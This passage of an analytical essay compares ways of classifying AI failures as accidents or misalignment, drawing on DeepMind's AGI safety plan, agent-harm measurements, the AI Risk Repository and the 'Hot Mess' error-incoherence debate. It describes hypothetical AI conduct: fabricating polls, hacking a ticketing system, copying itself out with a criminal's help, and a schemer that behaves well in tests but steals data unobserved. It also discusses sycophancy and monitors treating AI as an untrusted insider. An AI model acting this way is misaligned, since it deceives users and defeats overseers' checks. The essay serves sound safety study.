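|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

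A developer could improve the results in the first three rows just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting such an improvement as progress in safety. In the last two rows, however, more capable models were generally more sycophantic and did worse in the text games, even though they were better at recognising moral considerations.

These results support Hubinger's general point that some apparent safety problems are mostly capability problems. But Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and they consider verbal distinctions between capability and alignment too fragile to rely on. They advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability. Jones and colleagues' fourth criterion instead separates mistakes by what the agent wrote.

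Their other results do allow a rough comparison. They took 117 requests that had caused harm in Haiku or Opus and ran each three times on seven other agents. The share of requests that caused harm at least once ranged from 35.0% for EvoCUA-32B to 53.8% for OpenCUA-72B. In the OpenCUA series, the rate was 47.0% for the smallest agent, 43.6% for the middle one and 53.8% for the largest. The EvoCUA agents perform about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Operator, or better, on ordinary OSWorld tasks, and they had lower rates of harm than either.

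These figures give no sign that agents misread users less as they get better. But seven agents are too few to establish a trend, and a weak agent may avoid harm only because it can't complete the harmful step. Jones and colleagues also took the requests that had led Haiku to cause the worst harm and tried them on Claude Opus 4.6, which was new at the time. Opus still caused harm with 80% of the system requests and 70% of the others, according to the automatic evaluator and a preliminary check by people.

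### Mistakes that come before the improvement

Even when greater capability reduces mistakes, it may not do so soon enough. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and deletes the wrong file in 4% of them, or 40 files. Its more capable successor makes this mistake in 1% of tasks, but people trust it with 10,000 tasks a month, so it wrongly deletes 100 files. The monthly damage has more than doubled even though the agent is more reliable. Without backups, those files can't be recovered, however much later agents improve.

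Shah thought this sort of danger was manageable for well-motivated systems. He supported Christiano's division because an AI system that is trying to help may make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. He expected that such a system could easily see that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values better.

Wei Dai, a critic of the division, asked how a system could tell which actions are high-impact or irreversible before it knows what people value. The SSH change, for example, looks reversible because an administrator can switch password login off again in seconds, but that won't undo the harm if an attacker has already got in and copied private files. To recognise the risk, the agent has to know that the user cares about more than the current settings.

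Dai also doubted that the urgent problems all concern motivation. Christiano had originally said that he preferred his narrow definition partly because the other problems were less urgent. He later said that he should not have given this reason, since a definition is a bad way to decide which research matters. The same point limits Hubinger's argument. He may be right that an agent's mistakes by its own standard are a capabilities problem, but engineers may still need to prevent them before they give the agent access to anything it could destroy.

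### Written reasoning as evidence of purpose

Both the fourth criterion and the model's definition require some evidence of what an agent was trying to do. The agent's written reasoning helps distinguish a slip from a plan. Its action conflicts with its reasoning if it writes that it will save a file and then clicks Delete, but matches it if it writes that it will enable password login for the whole machine and then does so.

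The text is weaker evidence of why the agent chose the plan. An agent trying to serve the user and one trying only to finish the task could both write "I need to enable password authentication". The endorsement test gives opposite answers for these two agents, so we can't tell from that sentence whether the change was an accident.

The text may also be a poor record of what led to the action. Jones and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy, acknowledging that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its behaviour and that a model may obscure its intentions or deceive its readers. They use it anyway because earlier research found that monitors detect misaligned actions better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the actions.

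Operator doesn't write out its reasoning as it works, so the evaluator had to judge it by its actions alone. A deliberate deletion and a wrong click can leave the same record, so Operator's figures of 81.6% and 67.8% are weaker evidence of purposeful harm than Haiku's lower ones.

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself. In one demonstration, a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic. Its advice changed once medical help was certain, which is evidence that it had been trying to get the user to seek help.

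An engineer could test the SSH agent in a similar way by giving it a machine on which the new account can already log in with a password and the others can't. If the agent leaves the machine-wide setting alone, it probably made the earlier change only to give the new account access. If it still changes the setting, it probably took the machine-wide change to be part of the task.

The test can give the wrong result if the alteration affects more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding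 harm once the word appeared, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

Mentioning password login in the request could likewise remind the SSH agent about security, so the engineer should change the machine's settings and keep the request's wording the same. Even then, the agent may read the new settings and become more careful, so a single changed response is weak evidence of its earlier goal.

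## Google DeepMind's line between mistakes and misalignment

It is often hard to establish what an AI system was aiming at, so another way to sort its failures is by what it knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does this. The paper is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. It covers AI that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Rohin Shah, the lead author, had argued with Hubinger about safe exploration five years earlier.

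### Four areas of risk

The paper groups risks by what developers could do about them, which gives four areas:

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm that its developer doesn't want. For example, a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For example, it gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although it knows they are wrong.
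- *Mistakes*: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

The paper's example of a mistake involves an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. If the agent had known the line needed maintenance and overloaded it anyway, against the developer's wishes, the same power cut would be a case of misalignment.

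The areas can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues also don't claim that the areas cover everything.

### What counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very wide sense. In a footnote, they apply it to cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, or where training has taught it to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good.

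More precisely, Google DeepMind calls behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. The system doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words, as long as engineers could train a *probe*, a small program that detects it from the network's internal activity.

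An *extrinsic reason* is one outside the AI system. Suppose the system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The harm depends on the user being at a funeral, so this is a mistake.

Intrinsic reasons come in two kinds, though Shah and colleagues admit they may be hard to separate. One is incorrect training input, such as bad data or a faulty reward function. The other is flawed cognition, meaning false beliefs or unwanted goals that arise in the model for other reasons. Both could explain *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In research the paper cites, a model's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. The people who rated its answers in training may have preferred replies that matched their own views, which would be incorrect input. Part of the network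 may also infer the user's feelings and adjust the verdict to suit them, which would be flawed cognition.

The wide sense of "know" fits Shah and colleagues' remedy, *informed oversight*. Developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. For a human, "everything" would include unconscious biases. Someone who could read a network and its training records perfectly would find the cause of a biased decision but nothing about the funeral. To assess the risk of mistakes, developers also have to examine the setting in which people use the system.

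### Three standpoints in one test

As before, let h be an episode that ended in harm and I the set of outcomes that the developers intended. Leaving aside misuse and structural risks, the line is:

misalignment: h is not in I, and the reason for h lies in the model or its training

mistake: h is not in I, and the reason for h lies in the surroundings

The first condition, "h is not in I", is the same as the engineer's definition, except that only the developers' intentions count. DeepMind's line therefore divides failures that all fall under the engineer's definition. The second condition takes the model's standpoint into account, because the model's beliefs and goals can be reasons for the harm. A model without coherent goals can also meet this condition.

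The second condition treats the reward function as a possible cause of the harm, whereas the loss definition uses it as the standard for judging the harm. The burning boat in CoastRunners got a high score, so it was not an accident under the loss definition. In DeepMind's scheme, the high score shows that the reward function was faulty, and the boat is misaligned.

Shah and colleagues also count goal misgeneralisation as misalignment, so the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would be misaligned even though its reward function was correct.

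### A bias, a false belief and a gap in knowledge

The paper's example of a learned bias is a system that advises on loans and rejects too many applicants from minority groups. Suppose it learned from 100 past decisions about creditworthy people, in which loan officers approved 80 and rejected the 20 who belonged to a minority. If the system gets a point for each decision it matches, copying the officers earns 100 points and approving everyone earns 80. Training favours the bias, so it is not an accident under the loss definition. Shah and colleagues count it as misalignment because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. In this version, the training data are also at fault.

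For a false belief, they imagine a system that trades on the stock market. During training it gains reward when it makes money and loses reward when someone catches it trading illegally on inside information. Suppose an honest trade is worth 5 points, an illegal one is worth 10 if nobody notices and −20 if somebody does, and the chance of detection is 10%. The average value of an illegal trade is:

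0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Training therefore favours fraud. Shah and colleagues suggest training might even select a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. In everyday speech, such a system does not know it is doing wrong, but they still call it misaligned because it learned from its rewards to commit fraud and get away with it.

| Definition | Biased loan decisions | Fraud the system believes is legitimate | Overloaded power line |
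|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's definition | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| Model's definition | Doesn't apply if the system has no goals | Accident by the intention test, because it did not intend fraud | Accident, if the agent aims to keep the power on |
| Loss definition | Not an accident, because the training score rewards it | Accident only if somebody detects the fraud | Accident, if the score penalises power cuts |
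| DeepMind's line | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mistake |

Good intentions don't turn misalignment into a mistake either. In another scenario from the paper, an AI system helps plan a city and wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout. It knows most people wouldn't like this, but it believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it invents polls that show support for the plan.

The line is less clear for gaps in knowledge. As an example of a mistake, Shah and colleagues cite real AI systems that failed to recognise sarcasm and passed it on as serious advice, such as adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. But better training might have corrected this failure, so the cause seems to lie in the model and its training, which ought to make the bad advice a case of misalignment.

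One way to reconcile the example with the definition is to say that a network can't predict a factor it doesn't represent. If a probe could detect from the network's internal activity that the glue tip was a joke, the system "knew" and gave the advice anyway, so this would be misalignment; otherwise, it would be a mistake. But engineers can't try every possible probe, so a better one might succeed where theirs failed.

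When a language model states a false birthday, the error also begins with a gap in knowledge, but it probably counts as misalignment rather than a mistake. The pretrained model's own probabilities show that any date it states is likely to be wrong. If its developers then rewarded it for guessing, the reward is also an incorrect input. The test for intrinsic reasons, taken literally, still classifies the error as misalignment, although nobody could have expected the model to know the date.

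The clearest mistakes occur when the system lacks information about its situation. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. An agent working on one small part of a larger problem may not know the goals and constraints behind it.

### Shorter versions of the line

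*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's announcement of the plan, calls the third area "accidents" and defines misalignment as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions, without mentioning knowledge. In its example, someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and the system hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. This definition is easier to understand, but it doesn't settle whether the biased loan system is misaligned, because that system may not be pursuing any goal.

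News reports moved the line further. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described misalignment as the AI taking actions its programmers didn't intend. The overloaded power line would also fit that description. Fortune (2025) described mistakes as unexpected failures due to flaws in design or training, which would cover the loan system and the fraudulent trader.

The difference matters because DeepMind's plan sets mistakes aside. Much of the plan is about preventing flaws in training, but someone who relied on Fortune's wording would conclude that it ignores them.

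### Sorting risks by cause and intention

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, keep the question of who caused a harm separate from the question of whether it was intentional. They are based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, and they maintain a database of the risks that other people's reports and papers describe. The version of March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers had enough information to classify 1,480 of them by cause, with these results:

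| Question | Answer | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | Human | A decision or action by people | 38% |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system | 42% |
| | Other | Interaction between people and AI, or an unclear cause | 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
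| | Other | The document doesn't clearly specify | 30% |

They also recorded whether each risk arises before or after *deployment*, the point at which ordinary users get access to a system. An AI system causes harm after deployment unintentionally in 14% of the risks, intentionally in 5%, and with unclear intent in another 9%. The largest group, at 18%, is harm that people cause intentionally after deployment, which roughly corresponds to misuse.

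An unknown part of the 14% would count as misalignment under DeepMind's definition, so the 14% and the 5% do not match its categories of mistakes and misalignment. Slattery and colleagues give the example of an unintentional risk in which a system develops a bias because its training data are incomplete. Shah and colleagues would count a learned bias as misalignment.

The definition of intention also doesn't specify whose goal it refers to. Slattery and colleagues give the example of an AI system that somebody has intentionally programmed to deceive, where the goal is the programmer's. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, the outcome is unexpected given the engineers' goal, but expected if the agent's own goal is to reach the end of the level. This ambiguity may not matter much for Slattery and colleagues' purposes, because they coded each risk as the original document presented it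 and didn't try to work out the intention themselves.

The same database has a second classification, by type of harm, that is closer to DeepMind's line. It has one category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals or values, and another for systems that fail because they lack capability or robustness. Biased decisions fit neither category, because the classification has separate categories for discrimination.

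The shares measure how often documents list a kind of risk, not how often the harm happens or how serious it is, so the 14% is not evidence that DeepMind has neglected a large source of severe harm. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because a single reviewer classified each risk, discussing it with the team when necessary, and the researchers have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

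### Accidents as an amplifier of other risks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, has three main categories of risk: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks resemble DeepMind's structural ones and include mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as a *risk amplifier* rather than a fourth category. Risk amplifiers make all the other risks more likely and more severe. The other amplifiers are competition between developers, companies' indifference to known harms, failures of coordination, and unpredictability.

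They define accidents by contrast with misuse and misalignment, citing Shah and colleagues. In an accident, decisions by people or AI systems lead to harm without anyone foreseeing the consequences, even though the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. The causes they list include missing information and insufficient capability, as in DeepMind's account, but also coding errors and inadequate testing.

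A coding error can considerably change what a model learns. Grey and Segerie describe how someone at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward function while training GPT-2, an early language model. An offensive reply that should have earned −5 points, for example, would now earn 5. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the training had finished.

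Grey and Segerie would count this as an accident, because a person made a slip and nobody wanted the result. The model is misaligned by Shah and colleagues' test, because the reward function was an incorrect input to its training. Under the loss definition, the answer depends on which reward function one uses, because the offensive replies scored well under the function in the code but would have scored badly under the one the engineers meant to write.

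These descriptions can all be right, because they apply to different things. The engineers made a mistake, and it produced a misaligned model. DeepMind's line applies only to what the AI system did and why. Grey and Segerie's category also covers mistakes by the people who built the system, so it suggests a further remedy, checking the code and watching the training while it runs.

### Leaving mistakes out of the plan

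Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, for several reasons. They argue that defences against adversaries should also be strong enough to stop a system that does harm without meaning to. In settings without adversaries, as in much of industrial safety, ordinary precautions such as testing have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar. They add that developers are working hard to make AI systems more capable, which reduces mistakes, as Hubinger had argued.

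In the AXRP podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, co-author Samuel Albanie told Filan that the paper was partly meant to explain such choices and invite criticism of them.

This choice is easier to defend because DeepMind uses "know" in a wide sense. If a system had to be aware of the harm in the everyday sense, the biased loan decisions and the sincere fraud would both be mistakes, and the plan would leave them out. Under the wide sense they are misalignment, so DeepMind mostly sets aside failures caused by missing information or limited ability.

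The argument about adversaries is weaker for systems that already have permission to act. A defence that keeps hackers out of a power grid won't stop an agent that runs the grid. DeepMind's plan for misalignment includes defences that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, with limits on its access and a monitor that checks its actions. These could also prevent some mistakes, but a monitor with no record of the worn line would have no basis for flagging an action that overloads it.

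Past human mistakes are also an imperfect guide to AI mistakes. Different people usually make mistakes at different times and places. But if copies of one AI system run a hundred power stations using the same incomplete maintenance records, they could all overload their lines on the same hot afternoon.

Shah and colleagues' conclusion depends on people continuing to apply safety engineering to AI. Grey and Segerie agree that these practices should greatly reduce accidents, but they doubt that developers apply them consistently. In their view, much AI development follows the habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually just an inconvenience, and competition pushes companies to cut safety tests short. They want industry standards and regulation to enforce the practices.

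Shah and colleagues name four ways to reduce the risk from mistakes, and each would affect the power-grid agent differently:

- *Improve the system's capabilities.* A better agent might infer from small changes in voltage that the line is worn. It can't do so if none of its data reflect the wear.
- *Keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes.* The operators could leave the most important lines to people. The paper mentions that the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
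- *Use a shield*, a separate system that verifies that an action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system that cools data centres has worked in this way. A shield connected to a temperature sensor on the line could block the overload even if the maintenance records were wrong.
- *Deploy in stages.* The agent could start with a few minor lines and take on more as the engineers find and correct its errors, as developers of self-driving cars have done.

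These are sensible precautions for a power grid, where engineers know roughly what can go wrong. Shah and colleagues are less confident about two other settings. One is military use, where competition could lead a country to deploy an AI system despite the risks. The other is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have already warned about these organisms, but if they hadn't, an AI system might have created them without knowing the risks.

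Grey and Segerie describe chlorofluorocarbons as a historical parallel. People developed them for refrigerators and fire extinguishers and later discovered that they were destroying the ozone layer. There was no adversary, and testing a refrigerator would not have revealed the problem. Since the damage built up over many years and involved many companies, Shah and colleagues might call it a structural risk. But a new compound could do its damage faster. They imagine one with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, a fictional material in a Kurt Vonnegut novel.

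Informed oversight would not help with such a compound. The system that designed it could answer every question about its plan honestly without alerting its overseers to the danger, because neither the system nor its training contained that information. A shield would not help either, unless someone already knew which properties to check for. Staged testing is more promising, because testing a small sample in a sealed laboratory can reveal a danger that nobody predicted. It works only if the researchers test for the right effect and the first sample is too small to cause serious harm.

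## Errors that vary between runs and errors that repeat

Engineers can give an AI system the same task again and see whether it fails in the same way, even when they can't establish what it knew or wanted. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They compare errors that vary between runs to industrial accidents, and errors that repeat to the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post about the work, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry instead, and the plant melts down.

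They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper's title comes from a 2023 essay by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that as entities become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well.

### Bias and variance

The measurement needs a target, which is the outcome that counts as correct, and many runs of the same model on the same task. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the target. *Variance* is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. With squared error, the two add up exactly:

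error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A value of 0 means the model gives the same wrong answer on every run. A value near 1 means its average answer is close to the target and individual runs scatter around it.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. We can write each answer as a pair of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other. The correct answer is then (1, 0), and the wrong answer is (0, 1), which has a squared error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2.

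| Runs in which the model is right | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nine in ten | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On a single two-option question, error-incoherence is the share of runs in which the model is right. For a whole test, it is the sum of the variances for all the questions divided by the sum of the errors, so two models with the same accuracy can have different error-incoherence. A model that always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that gets each question right in half its runs has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

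A model can also be incoherent without ever being right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. Its average answer puts a third on each of those dates and nothing on the true one, so bias² is 1² + 3 × (1/3)² ≈ 1.33. The error is 2, which leaves a variance of about 0.67 and an error-incoherence of about 0.33. Even if the model gave a new wrong date on every run, its error-incoherence would stay below 0.5, lower than that of a model that is right nine times in ten.

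For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues replaced squared error with the kind of logarithmic loss that developers use in pretraining. They found similar patterns with both measures.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available family of models. The first three were leading models in the summer of 2025, when the work took place. The tasks all came with a target:

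- GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, and the target is the correct answer.
- SWE-bench asks an agent to repair faults in real software, and the target is to pass every *unit test*, a small automatic check of the code.
- Model-Written Evals ask a model how it would behave, for example if people wanted to disconnect it. The target is the answer that the people who built the test labelled as safe.

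Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, one set at a time, and collected three answers per question with each set. When they collected 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the average bias and variance across the test settled after about 30 answers, though the values for any one question could still change.

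In SWE-bench, every unit test gets its own score, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose a repair has two unit tests, and the agent fails the first in every run and the second in half the runs. The average error is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and bias² is (1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 0.625. The variance is the remaining 0.125, so the error-incoherence is 0.125 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.17, which means most of this agent's error repeats between runs.

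On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The open-ended version of the safety questions has no single correct wording, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only how much the lists varied. They generally varied more with longer reasoning too. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

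Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the answers with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence. The researchers got a similar result on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

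This rules out the simplest explanation but doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. One reader objected that a long argument can make more options look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern could come from the questions and have little to do with the models. When the researchers deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also counts against a simple causal link. A long answer is therefore a useful sign that another run might give a different result, but cutting the reasoning short wouldn't necessarily make the model more consistent.

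Averaging several of a model's answers makes the result more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.5, averaging groups of ten reduces variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to about 0.09. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't repeat and average, such as deleting a folder.

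### Larger models

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

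Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² on hard questions from 0.8 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2. Its total error falls from 1.2 to 0.4, but its error-incoherence rises from a third to a half. Something like this happened with Qwen3, where bias fell at a similar rate for easy and hard questions but variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones.

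A second experiment tested the effect of model size in a simpler setting. The researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, which they described as training a model to be a mesa-optimizer. They started each network from 4,096 different points and ran it for 2,048 steps from each. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which the researchers took as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. The networks always chose the most likely next symbol, so the variation came from the different starting points and not from repeated runs of one task.

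The paper also includes a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's essay. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. Eleven people's impressions of such different things are weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

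RobertM disputed the paper's emphasis on model size in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He read most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or increased with size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that the small networks and the survey both showed a clear rise in incoherence. But he described the overall relationship with size as complex and the relationship with task length as "extremely robust". The results do support the modest claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more consistent.

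*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also reports that larger models are generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but often less consistent between runs. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Consistency here covers successful runs as well, whereas error-incoherence concerns only the composition of errors.

### When a task is too long

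The link between length and incoherence can't continue indefinitely if tasks are scored only as pass or fail. Error-incoherence for one task is then the share of runs that pass, as in the two-option question. For a set of tasks, it can't be higher than the average pass rate, because tasks that always fail add error but no variance.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) shows how low that ceiling can get. On a set of embodied tasks, in which an agent has to act in physical surroundings, GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest length, but its success rate fell to 40.7%, then 25.9%, and finally 7.4% as the tasks got longer. The standard deviation over three runs was largest at the third length, at 23.1 percentage points, and was 6.4 points at both the shortest and longest lengths. Because the success rate at the longest length was 7.4%, error-incoherence under pass/fail scoring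 could be no higher than 0.074 there, and at least 92.6% of the error would be bias.

This shows that the agent couldn't do the task, not that it had acquired a wrong goal and was pursuing it steadily. It may have gone wrong in a different way each time, but a pass/fail score counts all those runs as the same failure. RobertM made a similar objection to the experiment with small networks. The smallest ones had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they tended to go somewhere else.

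### A share says nothing about the amount of harm

RobertM's main objection was that error-incoherence is only a proportion. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but he didn't think this ruled out the model coherently pursuing goals contrary to his interests.

The author who replied thought that this would still be a much better position. If such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time. This matters for harm that requires sustained effort. Suppose a harmful plan needs five separate runs of a model to make the same wrong choice. If each run independently has a 10% chance of making that choice, the plan succeeds once in 100,000 attempts on average, whereas it succeeds every time if the model always makes that choice.

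But the argument doesn't apply to harm that takes only one step. If one run in 1,000 melts down the power plant, the people living nearby are harmed even if the other 999 would have gone differently. Ranking models by error-incoherence can also be misleading. A model with an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of 0.5 has a bias² of 0.5, while a model with an error of 0.01 and an error-incoherence of 0 has a bias² of 0.01. The second model's errors are perfectly consistent, but it has a fiftieth of the first one's systematic error.

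RobertM added that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent, as does a rock. The author accepted this for the broken model, but said the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies a training objective and a way to compare the rock's outcomes with it. David Johnston, a commenter who partly defended the paper, thought the example did little to weaken it because the paper is about highly capable systems. That is reasonable, but the rock shows that low measured incoherence is no evidence of a goal.

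The measure also works poorly where varied behaviour is desirable. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, and said he wants a language model to vary its creative writing. Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a definite target, but much of what people ask AI systems to do has no such target.

Even where a target exists, it may not cover the harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found irreversible, destructive actions in some long runs that graders had scored as solved. If an agent passes every unit test but deletes somebody's files along the way, its error on SWE-bench is 0, with no bias and no variance.

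### Models that behave well during tests

RobertM also thought the paper "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", meaning models that hide a harmful goal until they can act on it. The author disagreed, because a deceptive model would consistently cause an outcome that people don't want, so its failures would be mostly bias.

This is correct if the researchers measure those failures. But RobertM pointed out in the discussion that such a model could look incoherent and friendly during testing. Suppose it makes a random slip in 1% of its test runs and otherwise gives the intended answer, but steals data whenever nobody is watching. Its measured error-incoherence would be about 0.99 under pass/fail scoring. The bias would appear only after deployment, in situations the tests had not covered.

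Johnston offered a better reason to think that variance is informative. A very capable system with the wrong goal usually has no reason to act at random, so its failures should repeat, as they did when the CoinRun agent kept running past the coin. A system that fails differently each time is therefore less likely to be skillfully pursuing a wrong goal. He considered the paper "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming, but welcomed the attempt to study the question.

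The researchers conceded part of the criticism. One wrote that the word "coherence" had confused readers, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Another apologised for the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper. They revised both the paper and the post, and now use the term "error-incoherence". However, in the revised abstract they still predict that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments compare answers with known targets on exams, software repairs and questionnaires, so they give little support to a forecast about systems that might have hidden goals.

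### Different failures with the same variance

A single variance figure can also combine failures that need different remedies. Another reader of the paper distinguished three cases. An agent may lose track of an important instruction it read early in a long task, never look for information it could have found with one more step, or take in everything relevant and still choose badly.

For example, a user tells an agent at the start of a task not to touch the folder of tax records, and 200 steps later the agent deletes it. Engineers could repeat the instruction just before the deletion and run the task again. If the agent now leaves the folder alone, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If the user never mentioned the folder, the engineers could prompt the agent to ask before deleting anything. If the agent still deletes the records after both changes, the fault probably lies in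 how it weighs the user's interests.

The reader expected lost instructions to cause most of the incoherence in long tasks. That would fit the link between incoherence and task length, but Hägele and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Variable errors and accidents

An error that another run might have avoided is accidental in a sense close to one ordinary use of the word. The exploring robot that collides in one episode in 100 is a good example. If the engineers score each episode by whether it includes a collision, the error-incoherence is 0.99.

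Repetition is a poor guide to whether a system made a mistake by its own standard, which is the test in the model's definition. In the table, each run scores 1 if it causes the harm and 0 if it doesn't, and the target is 0.

| Case | Error-incoherence | Accident under the model's definition? |
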